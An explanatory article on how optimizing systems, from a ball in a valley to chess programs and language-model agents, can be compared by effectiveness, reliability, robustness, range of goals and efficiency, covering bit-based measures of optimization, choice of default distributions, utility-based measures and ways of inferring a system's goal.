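# Comparing optimizing systems by the range of goals they can reach and how reliably they reach them

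## What an optimizing system is and what there is to compare

An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of states, its target, from a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Examples include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a team of builders putting up a house. Comparing such systems means asking how well each one reaches its target, how reliably, with what resources, and over what range of targets and conditions. The subject belongs mainly to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, and has older roots in cybernetics and in attempts to define machine intelligence. Dovetail, a research group in the field, acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition is generally accepted and that people mostly feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

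Some processes are easier to predict by where they end up than by the steps they take. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the example of someone playing against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, who will find it much easier to predict that the machine will win than to predict its moves. After a hard shot on a billiard table, by contrast, nobody can normally say where the balls will stop without following the collisions in between. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, tests such cases by interfering with them. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, the balls will probably come to rest in a quite different pattern. But if someone knocks out a wall of a half-built house overnight, the builders will put it back in the morning and finish the house.

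### Five examples

A ball in a valley is the simplest case. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and a shove on the way down only delays it. Beyond the valley's rim, it rolls somewhere else or stays put. Many people would hesitate to call this optimization, because optimization interests them as something surprising or impressive. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges this objection but still counts the ball as a case of optimization, though a less interesting one than agents.

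Natural selection changes populations, without anyone planning the result, by keeping the inherited variations whose carriers leave more offspring. Yudkowsky points out that although mutations arise by chance, which ones survive depends on how they affect reproduction, and over a few billion years the survivors add up to a rabbit. This is his reply to the familiar objection that shaking a box of atoms would never yield a rabbit, which he agrees is true of the box.

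Human engineers work towards a design on purpose. Yudkowsky's example is the Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10^29 atoms. Nearly every random rearrangement of just the air conditioner's parts would leave it not working. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster, safer and more economical cars are possible, but it is heavily optimized, because its designers had to find one of the very few arrangements that work. The design also depends on more than the individual engineer. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the same person, born a century earlier, would have built something far cruder. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimization processes, since a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as a crew.

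A chess program typically picks moves by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Its target is the set of final positions in which it has won.

A language-model agent is the most recent of the five. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text. In an agent, the model writes the next step, such as a command or a search query. Other software carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is done or the run stops. The user sets the goal in ordinary words, such as "find out why this program crashes" or "plan a trip for six people on a set budget."

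### The words for comparing them

An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the question requires. For a game of chess, "loss", "draw" and "win" are usually enough.

A preference ordering, such as loss, draw, win, ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better one is than another. The ordering can't be circular, but real processes sometimes are. For example, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. Yudkowsky concludes that we can't interpret such a cycle as optimization while it continues.

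A utility function ranks outcomes and also specifies how far apart they are in value. Suppose a player values a loss at 0, a draw at 0.5 and a win at 1. A rival who needs only a draw to take the tournament might value a draw at 0.9 and the other outcomes the same, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Both can choose between a safe line that always draws and a gamble that wins half the time and loses half the time. The gamble is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the player is indifferent, while the rival takes the draw. The scale and starting point are arbitrary, so values of 10, 20 and 30 would lead the player to the same choices as 0, 0.5 and 1.

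The default distribution gives the probabilities that outcomes would have if the system were absent or acted at random. If random legal moves against some opponent would win 1 game in 1,000, draw 9 and lose 990, the default probability is 0.1 per cent for a win and 1 per cent for a draw or better. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits, from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), starts from probabilities like these. Someone has to choose the default, and that choice can greatly change the probabilities. A working car is extremely unlikely if the alternative is parts thrown together at random, but quite likely if the alternative is another competent engineer with the same budget.

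The environment is whatever the system acts on and receives information from. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate it with a game. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, "one head" is right half the time, so a player who always guesses it earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing "one head" earns an average of 18 cents a round, while always guessing "two heads" would earn 81. A player who keeps count of the results can notice the bias and switch guesses, and will do well in both environments.

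### Six questions in one

"How good an optimizer is it?" can mean several things, and the term "optimization power" has been used for three of them. Yudkowsky uses it for the improbability of the result. Dovetail's *Optimization* reserves it for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) uses it for the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others.

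Two hypothetical hospital robots illustrate the differences. Both carry blood samples from a ward to the laboratory, but one, the line-follower, tracks a stripe on the floor, while the other, the navigator, steers using cameras and a map of the building.

A system's effectiveness is how high its outcomes rank in the preference ordering. The line-follower makes the trip in 4 minutes and the navigator, which takes a short cut, makes it in 3, so the navigator is more effective on a normal run.

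Reliability is how often the system reaches its target over repeated runs. The line-follower arrives on 998 runs in 1,000 and the navigator on 920. When a run fails, a porter has to find the sample, and it reaches the laboratory an hour after it set out. Including failed runs, the average delivery takes about 4.1 minutes for the line-follower and 7.6 for the navigator. A hospital for which every minute matters equally should prefer the line-follower. One that needs a few samples within three and a half minutes, and can't use them after that, should prefer the navigator. Both hospitals rank delivery times the same way, so a utility function is needed to distinguish their preferences.

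Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can withstand and still reach its target. A trolley parked on the stripe stops the line-follower, but the navigator drives round it. If trolleys block the stripe on one run in five, the line-follower's successes fall from 998 to about 798 in 1,000, well below the navigator's 920. The 998 figure applies only to a clear corridor, so a success rate should be reported with the disturbances that could occur.

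Optimizing systems also differ in the range of goals they can pursue. A system is more retargetable if a smaller change is enough to make it pursue a different target equally well. An operator can send the navigator to the pharmacy with a few keystrokes, but would have to close the corridor and paint a new line to send the line-follower there.

The range of goals a system can reach is different from its generality, which is the range of environments and tasks in which it succeeds, though the two are easily confused. The navigator can reach any room in its own hospital but can't find its way around the one next door, because it has no map of that building. The line-follower works in any building that has a stripe. Which of them copes with more environments depends on how we count buildings, so any measure of generality needs a rule for counting environments. Such a rule is central to Legg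 and Hutter's measure.

The last thing to compare is efficiency, which is what a system achieves relative to the time, computation, data, energy or earlier design work it uses. The navigator draws more power, and somebody had to map the hospital and write the steering software. Which of two systems ranks higher can also depend on how long they run. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that earns 0.9 points in every round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns a full point each round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at round 640, and by round 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that if we ignore the resources used, the "best" algorithm would usually be an exhaustive search, which tries everything.

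Whether all this could fit on one scale is an open question. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) notes that information was a vague notion until Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits, and asks whether optimization could become measurable too. A single score for the two robots would need weights for minutes, lost samples, blocked corridors and electricity. The hospital could choose those weights, but the score would then reflect the hospital's priorities as much as the robots' performance.

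### Where the comparison comes from

The older strand is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state and a goal.

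Wiener and Bigelow published the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. They granted that "may be interpreted" might seem too vague for the distinction to be useful, but argued that recognising some behaviour as purposeful is both unavoidable and useful. The philosopher Richard Taylor answered the essay at length in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, where he remarked that its suggestions had come to matter more than anyone could see when it appeared. Negative feedback explains how a thermostat or a guided missile keeps to its target, but it does not by itself supply a score for comparing the two.

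Legg and Hutter wanted a score that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ would not work because it only measures a person relative to other people. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They deliberately left out memory, reasoning and every other specific capacity, treating intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they are in a given system.

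In posts from September and October 2008, Yudkowsky measured optimization by how small a target a process hits compared with all the possible outcomes. He then proposed dividing this measure by the resources used, and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He did not expect anyone to calculate exact values outside small, formal problems, and offered the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

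Flint's 2020 essay shifted the emphasis from the improbability of the result to recovery from disturbance. It also treats the builders and the house as one physical system, without first separating an optimizer from what it optimizes. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A hole-in-one is very improbable and the golfer ranks it very high, but nothing corrects the ball's flight if a gust catches it. The ball in the valley rolls back to the bottom after almost any push, though that result is not improbable.

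### First impressions of the five

The LessWrong wiki page *Optimization* makes the usual comparison. It rates Deep Blue far above nearly all humans at chess but close to useless at anything else, and it treats humans and evolution as more general. It also says that nobody quite knows what it would mean for evolution to play chess. The table below lists common impressions of this kind, none of them measured. The entry for natural selection is open to doubt, because eyes, wings and immune systems are very different achievements but may all be means to one end, leaving more descendants.

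| System | Range of goals | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | A single one, the bottom | Almost perfect inside the valley |
| Natural selection | Very wide, judging by the variety of living things | High, given enough generations |
| Human engineer | Very wide | Good on familiar problems, lower on new ones |
| Chess program | A single one, winning at chess | Very high |
| Language-model agent | Very wide, almost anything a user can describe | Uneven |

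## How small a target is hit: measuring effectiveness in bits

Yudkowsky's measure expresses effectiveness in bits. The less likely a result at least as good as the system's would have been by default, the more bits the system scores. The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so in principle a chess program and a team of builders can be scored on the same scale. The measure needs a preference ordering and a default distribution, and most disagreements about it concern one or the other.

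### From a ranking to bits

Start by ranking the outcomes from worst to best. Then add up the default probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, including that outcome and any ties. Minus the base-two logarithm of the total is the score:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are eight outcomes, equally likely by default, and a system reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the target covers 1/4 of the default probability. Each bit represents a halving of the target, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1, and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

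If only one random try in a million would match a result, that result scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. In the earlier chess example, playing random legal moves won 1 game in 1,000 and won or drew 1 in 100. A win against the same opponent therefore scores 10 bits, a draw scores 6.6 and a loss scores 0.

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives a practical reason for using the logarithm: the probabilities soon become absurdly small. Getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries. Logarithms also let scores from independent tasks be added. If a system hits a target with a default probability of 1/4 in one task and 1/8 in another, independent task, the default probability of doing as well in both is 1/32. That is 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the first task and 3 bits for the second.

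Adding scores across tasks works only if "as good" means as good in each task separately. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins and wants heads. Each head scores 1 bit and each tail 0, so two heads and a tail total 2 bits. But if only the number of heads matters, the score is 1 bit, because four of the eight possible results have at least two heads. Anyone adding scores has to decide whether success in one task can make up for failure in another.

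### What random trying scores

A system that acts at random also scores above zero bits. Suppose outcomes vary continuously, with no ties, and the system draws one from the default distribution. The share of the distribution at least as good as its draw is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Half of all draws therefore score less than 1 bit, a quarter score between 1 and 2, an eighth between 2 and 3, and so on. The average is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

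If the system makes N independent random tries and keeps the best, that try scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N) / ln 2 bits on average. This is because the scores of random tries follow the same distribution as the lifetimes of radioactive atoms. Out of N atoms, the first decays, on average, after 1/N of an average lifetime. The next takes a further 1/(N − 1), and so on until the last, which takes one more average lifetime. The best try corresponds to the last atom to decay, and the average lifetime corresponds to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

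| Random tries, keeping the best | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 7.48 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 |

When the number of random tries, N, is large, doubling it adds about one bit. A system that averages 10.8 bits does as well as picking the best of 1,000 random tries, whether or not it searches randomly. Averaging 20 bits by luck would take about 590,000 tries.

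The calculation also shows that the worst outcome scores zero, while a system with no influence on events scores above zero on average. How far above depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. A single random try averages 1.44 bits with continuous outcomes and 1.09 with eight equally likely ones. With the three chess results it averages only 0.07, because random play nearly always loses and a loss scores zero. A score of 1 bit could be far better than chance in one problem and worse than chance in another, so the chance score should be reported with it.

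Deliberate failure is harder to see on this scale. A player who always loses at chess on purpose scores 0, barely below the random player's 0.07. One remedy is to score changes instead of final results. Going from the fourth best of eight equally likely outcomes to the best then counts as plus 2 bits, and the reverse as minus 2.

### Expected bits and success rates

A single high score may be luck. A bet on one number at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets wins an average of once in 37 spins. A win scores 5.2 bits and a loss scores zero, so the average over many spins is 0.14 bits, and no way of choosing the number can raise it on a fair wheel. mattmacdermott scores an action by this kind of average, its expected bits, which is the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it.

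The less reliable of two systems can score higher in expected bits. Suppose one safecracker opens safes with six-digit codes on 60 per cent of attempts, and another opens bicycle locks with three-digit codes on 99 per cent. One code in a million is a target of about 20 bits, and one in a thousand is about 10. If failures count as zero, the first safecracker averages 12 bits per attempt and the second 9.9. The first would stay ahead unless their success rate fell below about 50 per cent.

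Someone locked out of a bicycle needs to know how often each safecracker can open that lock, which can't be worked out from the 12-bit average. An average of 12 bits could come from hitting a 20-bit target 60 per cent of the time or a 12-bit target every time. To separate effectiveness from reliability, a comparison has to state both the size of the target and the success rate on it.

### Easy results with high scores

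Bits measure how rare a result is, which often differs from how hard it was to get. A commenter on mattmacdermott's review imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the presser's own preferences and one that produces a taco. If the best world has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring by default, the first button is worth about 30 bits and the second perhaps 1 or 2, even though both are equally easy to press.

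Much of the oddity comes from leaving the buttons out of the default. Most of the 30 bits should be credited to whoever built the machine that produces the best possible world. If the default is instead a person who presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a probability of 1/2, and choosing it scores 1 bit.

This treatment doesn't work for some other cases. A comment on AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* compares two problems with the same chance of success. In the first, a program has to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. In the second, it has to find the pattern of trues and falses that makes a long logical formula true. If each problem has one answer among 2^300 candidates, solving either scores 300 bits. An ordinary computer can solve the first in an instant, but nobody knows an efficient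 method that solves every problem of the second kind. Any default that treats all candidates as equally likely gives the two programs the same score.

A similar objection concerns the shape of the problem. A climber who always goes uphill will reach the top of a landscape with one hill, but in a landscape with thousands of hills will usually end up on a minor one. Yet the highest point may be equally rare in both, so reaching it would count for the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that his measure was never meant to describe effort, which depends on the search method, since a problem that is hard for one method may be trivial for another. He handled effort separately, by dividing bits by the resources used.

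Measuring a problem's difficulty may require a separate theory. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter start by observing that no established formal framework relates optimization problems to the algorithms that solve them. Until one exists, a high score in bits is weak evidence of a sophisticated method.

When a game has been solved, it raises the question of whether to credit the program that plays it or whoever found the solution. A program can play checkers provably correctly from the usual starting position. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that playing checkers therefore requires no optimization at all, since the program follows its solution as mechanically as water runs downhill. Another objected that someone still had to produce the solution. Both can be right if they assume different defaults. The program's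 results are as improbable as ever compared with random moves, but unremarkable in a world where anyone can download the program.

Yudkowsky had made much the same point about Deep Blue. Building the machine was a single achievement for its programmers, however many games it went on to play. But if each win is worth 10 bits against random play, 100 independent wins add up to about 1,000 bits. People tend to be much more impressed by the writing of the program than by each additional win. They also discount anything that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He concluded that impressiveness to humans is more complicated than optimization and a poor starting point for measuring it.

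Bits also don't separate skill from circumstances. An idiot king can bring about rarer results than a brilliant peasant, so the king scores higher. That is correct if the question is who gets more of what they want. Yudkowsky did not equate raw bits with intelligence, and to compare the two people's skill, we would have to put them in the same circumstances.

### Choosing the default distribution

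In several of these cases, the score changed when the default did. The simplest version of the measure has no separate default and counts possible outcomes as though all were equally likely. This can give strange results. Suppose a program has to print a whole number and prefers the smallest, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, 0 is the best of 10^10 numbers and scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the same program printing the same answer scores 66 bits, because there are more worse numbers it could have printed.

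Counting also gives too high a score to people who are easy to please. One commenter's example was a person who is happy watching television at home. Among all the ways the world's atoms could be arranged, very few include that person, a sofa and a working television, so counting would give an enormous score. If the default is what would have happened anyway, the probability of this outcome is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. The second score is clearly better, since the person got what they wanted without having to change anything.

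If the baseline is what would have happened anyway, the score depends on the surroundings. The same commenter compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. If someone wandering around Berkeley would come across a taco half the time, having one there scores 1 bit. If the chance in the desert is 1 in 4,096, having one there scores 12 bits. The difference seems right, because the desert taco takes more arranging. But calculating it requires knowing how hard tacos are to get in each place, and the commenter argued that working this out is nearly the whole problem the measure was supposed to solve.

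The same event may have several reasonable defaults. The table shows the score of one chess win under three of them, using invented probabilities.

| What would have happened otherwise | Chance of a win | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| A club player takes over | 1 in 4 | 2.0 |
| A slightly older version of the program plays | 9 in 10 | 0.15 |

When each system reaches one definite outcome, changing the default probabilities can widen or close the gaps between their scores but can't reverse their order. The order can reverse when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there are three outcomes, worst, middle and best. One system always reaches the middle, and another reaches the best half the time and the worst half the time. If all three outcomes are equally likely by default, the first system averages 0.58 bits and the second 0.79. If the default probabilities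 are instead 60 per cent for the worst, 10 for the middle and 30 for the best, the first averages 1.32 bits and the second 0.87.

Imagining what would happen without the system isn't always simple either. Suppose a friend is driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. To score the friend, the visitor might imagine a car that turns at random at each junction. This differs from what the visitor actually believes, because the visitor knows the friend's purpose and so expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns. The default therefore has to leave out that purpose but keep the streets, the car and the traffic. This is easy with one driver but much harder with an economy or an ecosystem, where it may be unclear which parts make up the optimizer.

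Defenders of the measure reply that it was always meant to be relative to a prior, the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the result. On this reading, the score is how surprised a person would be by the result if they believed no optimizer was present. A critic objected that learning how a system works would then make it less of an optimizer, and that to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. The answer was that the person need not hold the belief. An engineer who understands a chess program completely can still calculate how rarely random moves would win. This seems to answer the objection about knowledge well, but it leaves the choice of prior open, and scores are comparable only if they use the same prior.

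A result is evidence for an optimizer only if it is more probable with an optimizer than without one. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for a process that optimizes, but a commenter pointed out an exception. If any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against there being one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The calculation assumes that we know the system's preferences, and inferring those from behaviour is a separate problem.

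### What a ranking leaves out

Armstrong's main objection in 2012 was that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He wrote that an AI is nothing to fear if its plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. Readers replied that the small gain is due to the problem. If solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is correct, but it also means that measuring how much difference a system makes requires looking at values as well as bits.

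When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking is not enough to decide which of two systems did better. Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7. An even chance of the best and the fourth best averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. If the best outcome is instead worth ten trillion, the gamble is vastly better than the certain outcome, but the ranking and the bits stay the same. If the second best is also raised, to one less than ten trillion, the certain outcome is far better, again with no change in bits.

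*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) concludes that a ranking of outcomes alone cannot compare systems that spread their chances over several outcomes. This covers most cases of interest, since most real environments are uncertain. Averaging bits allows a comparison, but only by treating each outcome's bits as its value. This turns the ranking into a utility function in which the default distribution sets how far apart the outcomes are in value.

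Replacing ranks with utilities is hard because the scale and starting point of a utility function are arbitrary. If doubling every utility or adding ten to each changes a measure's result, the result depends on the choice of units. The agent-foundations researcher Alex Altair ran into this problem in 2012, when he tried to define optimization by the rate at which expected utility changes. He tentatively divided that rate by the size of the expected utility. A rise from 10 to 11 then counts as 0.1, as does a rise from 100 to 110, so the scale no longer matters. But adding 90 to every utility turns the first rise into one from 100 to 101, which counts as only 0.01. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called the attempt promising but inconclusive. Altair later argued for defining optimization by orderings alone and using utilities only for agents that have to choose between gambles.

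mattmacdermott's review tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It then asked what share of the default expected utility, counted from that point, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, the top two supply 13 of the total of 28, so reaching the second best scores 1.11 bits. Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant changes nothing.

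Unfortunately, the score now depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. If we add a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the second-best outcome's score nearly doubles, to 2.00 bits. mattmacdermott says this effect can push the score as low as one likes, but with the definition as given, the score rises towards what the plain ranking would give. The complaint still stands, because an impossible outcome changes the score.

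### Utilities as description lengths

Bits can also measure the length of an outcome's description in a code. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions and rare things long ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a code is designed for a distribution in which an outcome has probability p, that outcome's description is ideally −log₂ p bits long. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) applies this to goals. For any utility function on a finite set of outcomes, there is a code in which better outcomes have shorter descriptions, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length.

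The construction assigns each outcome a weight of 2 to the power of its utility, then divides each weight by the total to get a probability. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 1, 2 and 4, and so probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The outcomes' descriptions are 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits long, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit.

This exact correspondence is also why the construction doesn't measure optimization. Utilities of 0, 2 and 4 express the same preferences as 0, 1 and 2, but the weights become 1, 4 and 16, and the descriptions become 4.4, 2.4 and 0.4 bits long. Going from worst to best now saves 4 bits instead of 2. mattmacdermott concluded that the extra bits one action gains over another are just a relabeling of the extra expected utility. The number of extra bits therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

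One reader of the 2021 post also objected that a description can't be shorter than zero bits, whereas utility has no maximum for someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. johnswentworth answered that each description then becomes infinitely long, but the differences between them stay finite, and only differences affect choices. Another reader doubted that saving bits has much to do with gaining utility. If there are 2^100 possible states of the world, and someone hates a randomly chosen quarter of them and likes the rest equally, specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits, compared with 100 for any state at all. Guaranteeing a liked state therefore narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however much that person cares about the difference.

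### Six conditions and what they leave

An August 2023 sequel to mattmacdermott's review sets out conditions that a utility-based measure should satisfy. Such a measure scores an action's whole distribution of outcomes against the default. The table lists the sequel's six formal conditions and shows which of them Yudkowsky's expected bits meet.

| Condition | What it requires | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
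| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities make small changes in the score | Fail |
| Scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | Meet |
| Shifting | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Meet |
| Zero for no change | If expected utility stays at its default level, the score is 0 | Fail |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | Fail |
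| Linearity | An even mixture of two distributions scores halfway between them | Meet |

Three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are enough to show each failure. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 towards 4, that score stays the same until the two tie, then drops to 0.58. A random draw leaves expected utility at its default level but averages more than 0 bits. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes averages 0.79 bits, more than the 0.58 for getting the middle outcome with certainty, although the gamble's expected utility is 2 and the middle outcome's is 3.

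A seventh, informal condition was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. We should learn something from it that we don't learn from expected utility, much as we learn something from information that we don't learn from odds. The main result is that the first six conditions almost rule this out, because a measure meets all six only if it is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores 0, and rescaled. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. On this measure, the certain middle outcome described above correctly scores higher than the gamble, at 0.17 compared with −0.08.

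The result assumes a finite set of outcomes, a known utility function and default distribution, and a single act of optimization rather than a series. It also has to exclude complete indifference between outcomes, which scores 0. Shrinking any utility function towards indifference leaves its score unchanged, so continuity would otherwise force every score to be 0. The result does not strictly prove that all seven conditions conflict, because "interesting" has no formal definition. The scale may depend on the default distribution and the utilities in complicated ways, and someone might still find a scale that reveals something new.

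Another option is to reject the conditions. Suppose someone cares only about income and can either take a menial job or carry out a robbery that pays less. Strict monotonicity requires the job to score higher, even though getting away with the robbery may be much harder. Anyone who thinks optimization is about how difficult a result is to achieve, as Yudkowsky's bits suggest, has reason to drop that condition, though those who want to credit only useful achievements will keep it.

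Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up linearity instead. His measure starts with disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes from their defaults, regardless of anyone's preferences. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high, so changes that do nothing for the goal don't raise the score. When expected utility falls, a matching rule gives a negative score. Garrabrant measures disturbance in bits using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

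Suppose a fair coin is the default and someone wants heads. On Garrabrant's measure, a device that produces heads 90 per cent of the time scores 0.74 bits, and one that does so 99 per cent of the time scores 2.3. On Yudkowsky's measure, the same two devices average 0.9 and 0.99 bits. A device that never fails scores exactly 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure. It scores infinitely many on Garrabrant's, because it never produces tails, which the default produces half the time. No physical device is that reliable, but a very reliable device's score on Garrabrant's measure depends mainly on its failure rate, which may be too small to estimate.

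## Working out which goal a system pursues

Every score of effectiveness needs a preference ordering, but an observer often has to infer that ordering from behaviour alone. Suppose a chess player loses 95 games out of 100. The player could be weak and trying to win, or strong and bribed to lose. The record is very poor if the goal is to win and nearly perfect if the goal is to lose.

Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour risks being circular, because any behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving that way. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer could say that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. The paper also cites a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals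 from behaviour. A reward function that is always zero fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. If such goals count, every system achieves its goal perfectly, so the comparison can't distinguish between systems.

### Goals that shorten the description

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes attributing a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the whole message describing what happens. Stating the goal and how capable the system is takes up part of the message, so it must shorten the rest by more than that.

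Recording 30 coin tosses that come out in a random-looking order takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted exactly this sequence takes slightly more, because stating the goal means writing out the same 30 bits and adding a few for the claim that there is a mind. The goal doesn't shorten the description, so there is no reason to suppose it.

A coin that always lands heads is easy to describe briefly, but saying "it always wants to land heads" adds nothing to saying "it always lands heads." Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that there must be no better description that leaves out the goal.

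A strong chess player meets both conditions. As with Deep Blue, a spectator can predict the win much more easily than the next move. If the spectator can narrow each move to four equally likely options, that leaves 2 bits of uncertainty per move, or 80 bits over a 40-move game. But if the player wins 99 per cent of the time, recording a win takes only about 0.01 bits, compared with 10 bits for a spectator who expects the player to move at random. Over 100 games, knowing the goal saves nearly 1,000 bits, far more than it takes to state the goal.

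Yudkowsky argues that a goal explains a system better than a mechanism does when we can disturb the system enough to lose track of its steps but still predict a narrow final outcome. For example, a new opponent may change every move of the game without changing the result. The two hospital robots differ in the same way. We can predict every turn the line-follower makes from the rule "follow the stripe", but the navigator's turns depend on where people have left their trolleys, so we can predict only its destination.

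When the goal is unknown, the observer has to use some of the evidence to identify it. If the navigator's first few trips suggest that it is heading for the laboratory, only later trips can test that idea.

This is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The main alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict this from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For Dennett, the intentional stance is justified when it is useful for prediction, which can depend on who is predicting. Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention the human's goals.

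### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how useful a goal is for predicting a system's choices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict those choices by assuming the system pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

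1. Choose the decision and the target. Here the decision is which way the mouse moves, and the target is whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function for the target, such as 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese.
3. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives one model of the mouse for each level of skill, and assumes as little else as possible.
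4. Find the model that best predicts the mouse's actual choices, and compare it with random guessing.

For a single decision, the models in step 3 give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β stands for skill. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably. The score is:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log₂ (probability the model gave to the action taken) + log₂ (number of possible actions)

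If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts this with certainty. The first logarithm is 0 and the second is 1, so the mouse scores 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 75 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 75 per cent, which corresponds to a β of about 1.1. The first term averages 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = −0.81, and adding 1 gives 0.19 bits. MacDermott and colleagues also get 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but they use natural logarithms, and their result equals 0.28 bits.

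A model that overestimates the mouse's skill can score worse than guessing. If it predicts with 99 per cent confidence that the mouse will reach the cheese, but the mouse gets there only 75 per cent of the time, it scores −0.67 bits. The measure therefore searches over all levels of skill instead of assuming a perfect mouse.

The score is also the average evidence each choice provides against random behaviour. At 0.19 bits a choice, 100 choices typically provide about 19 bits, or odds of about half a million to one.

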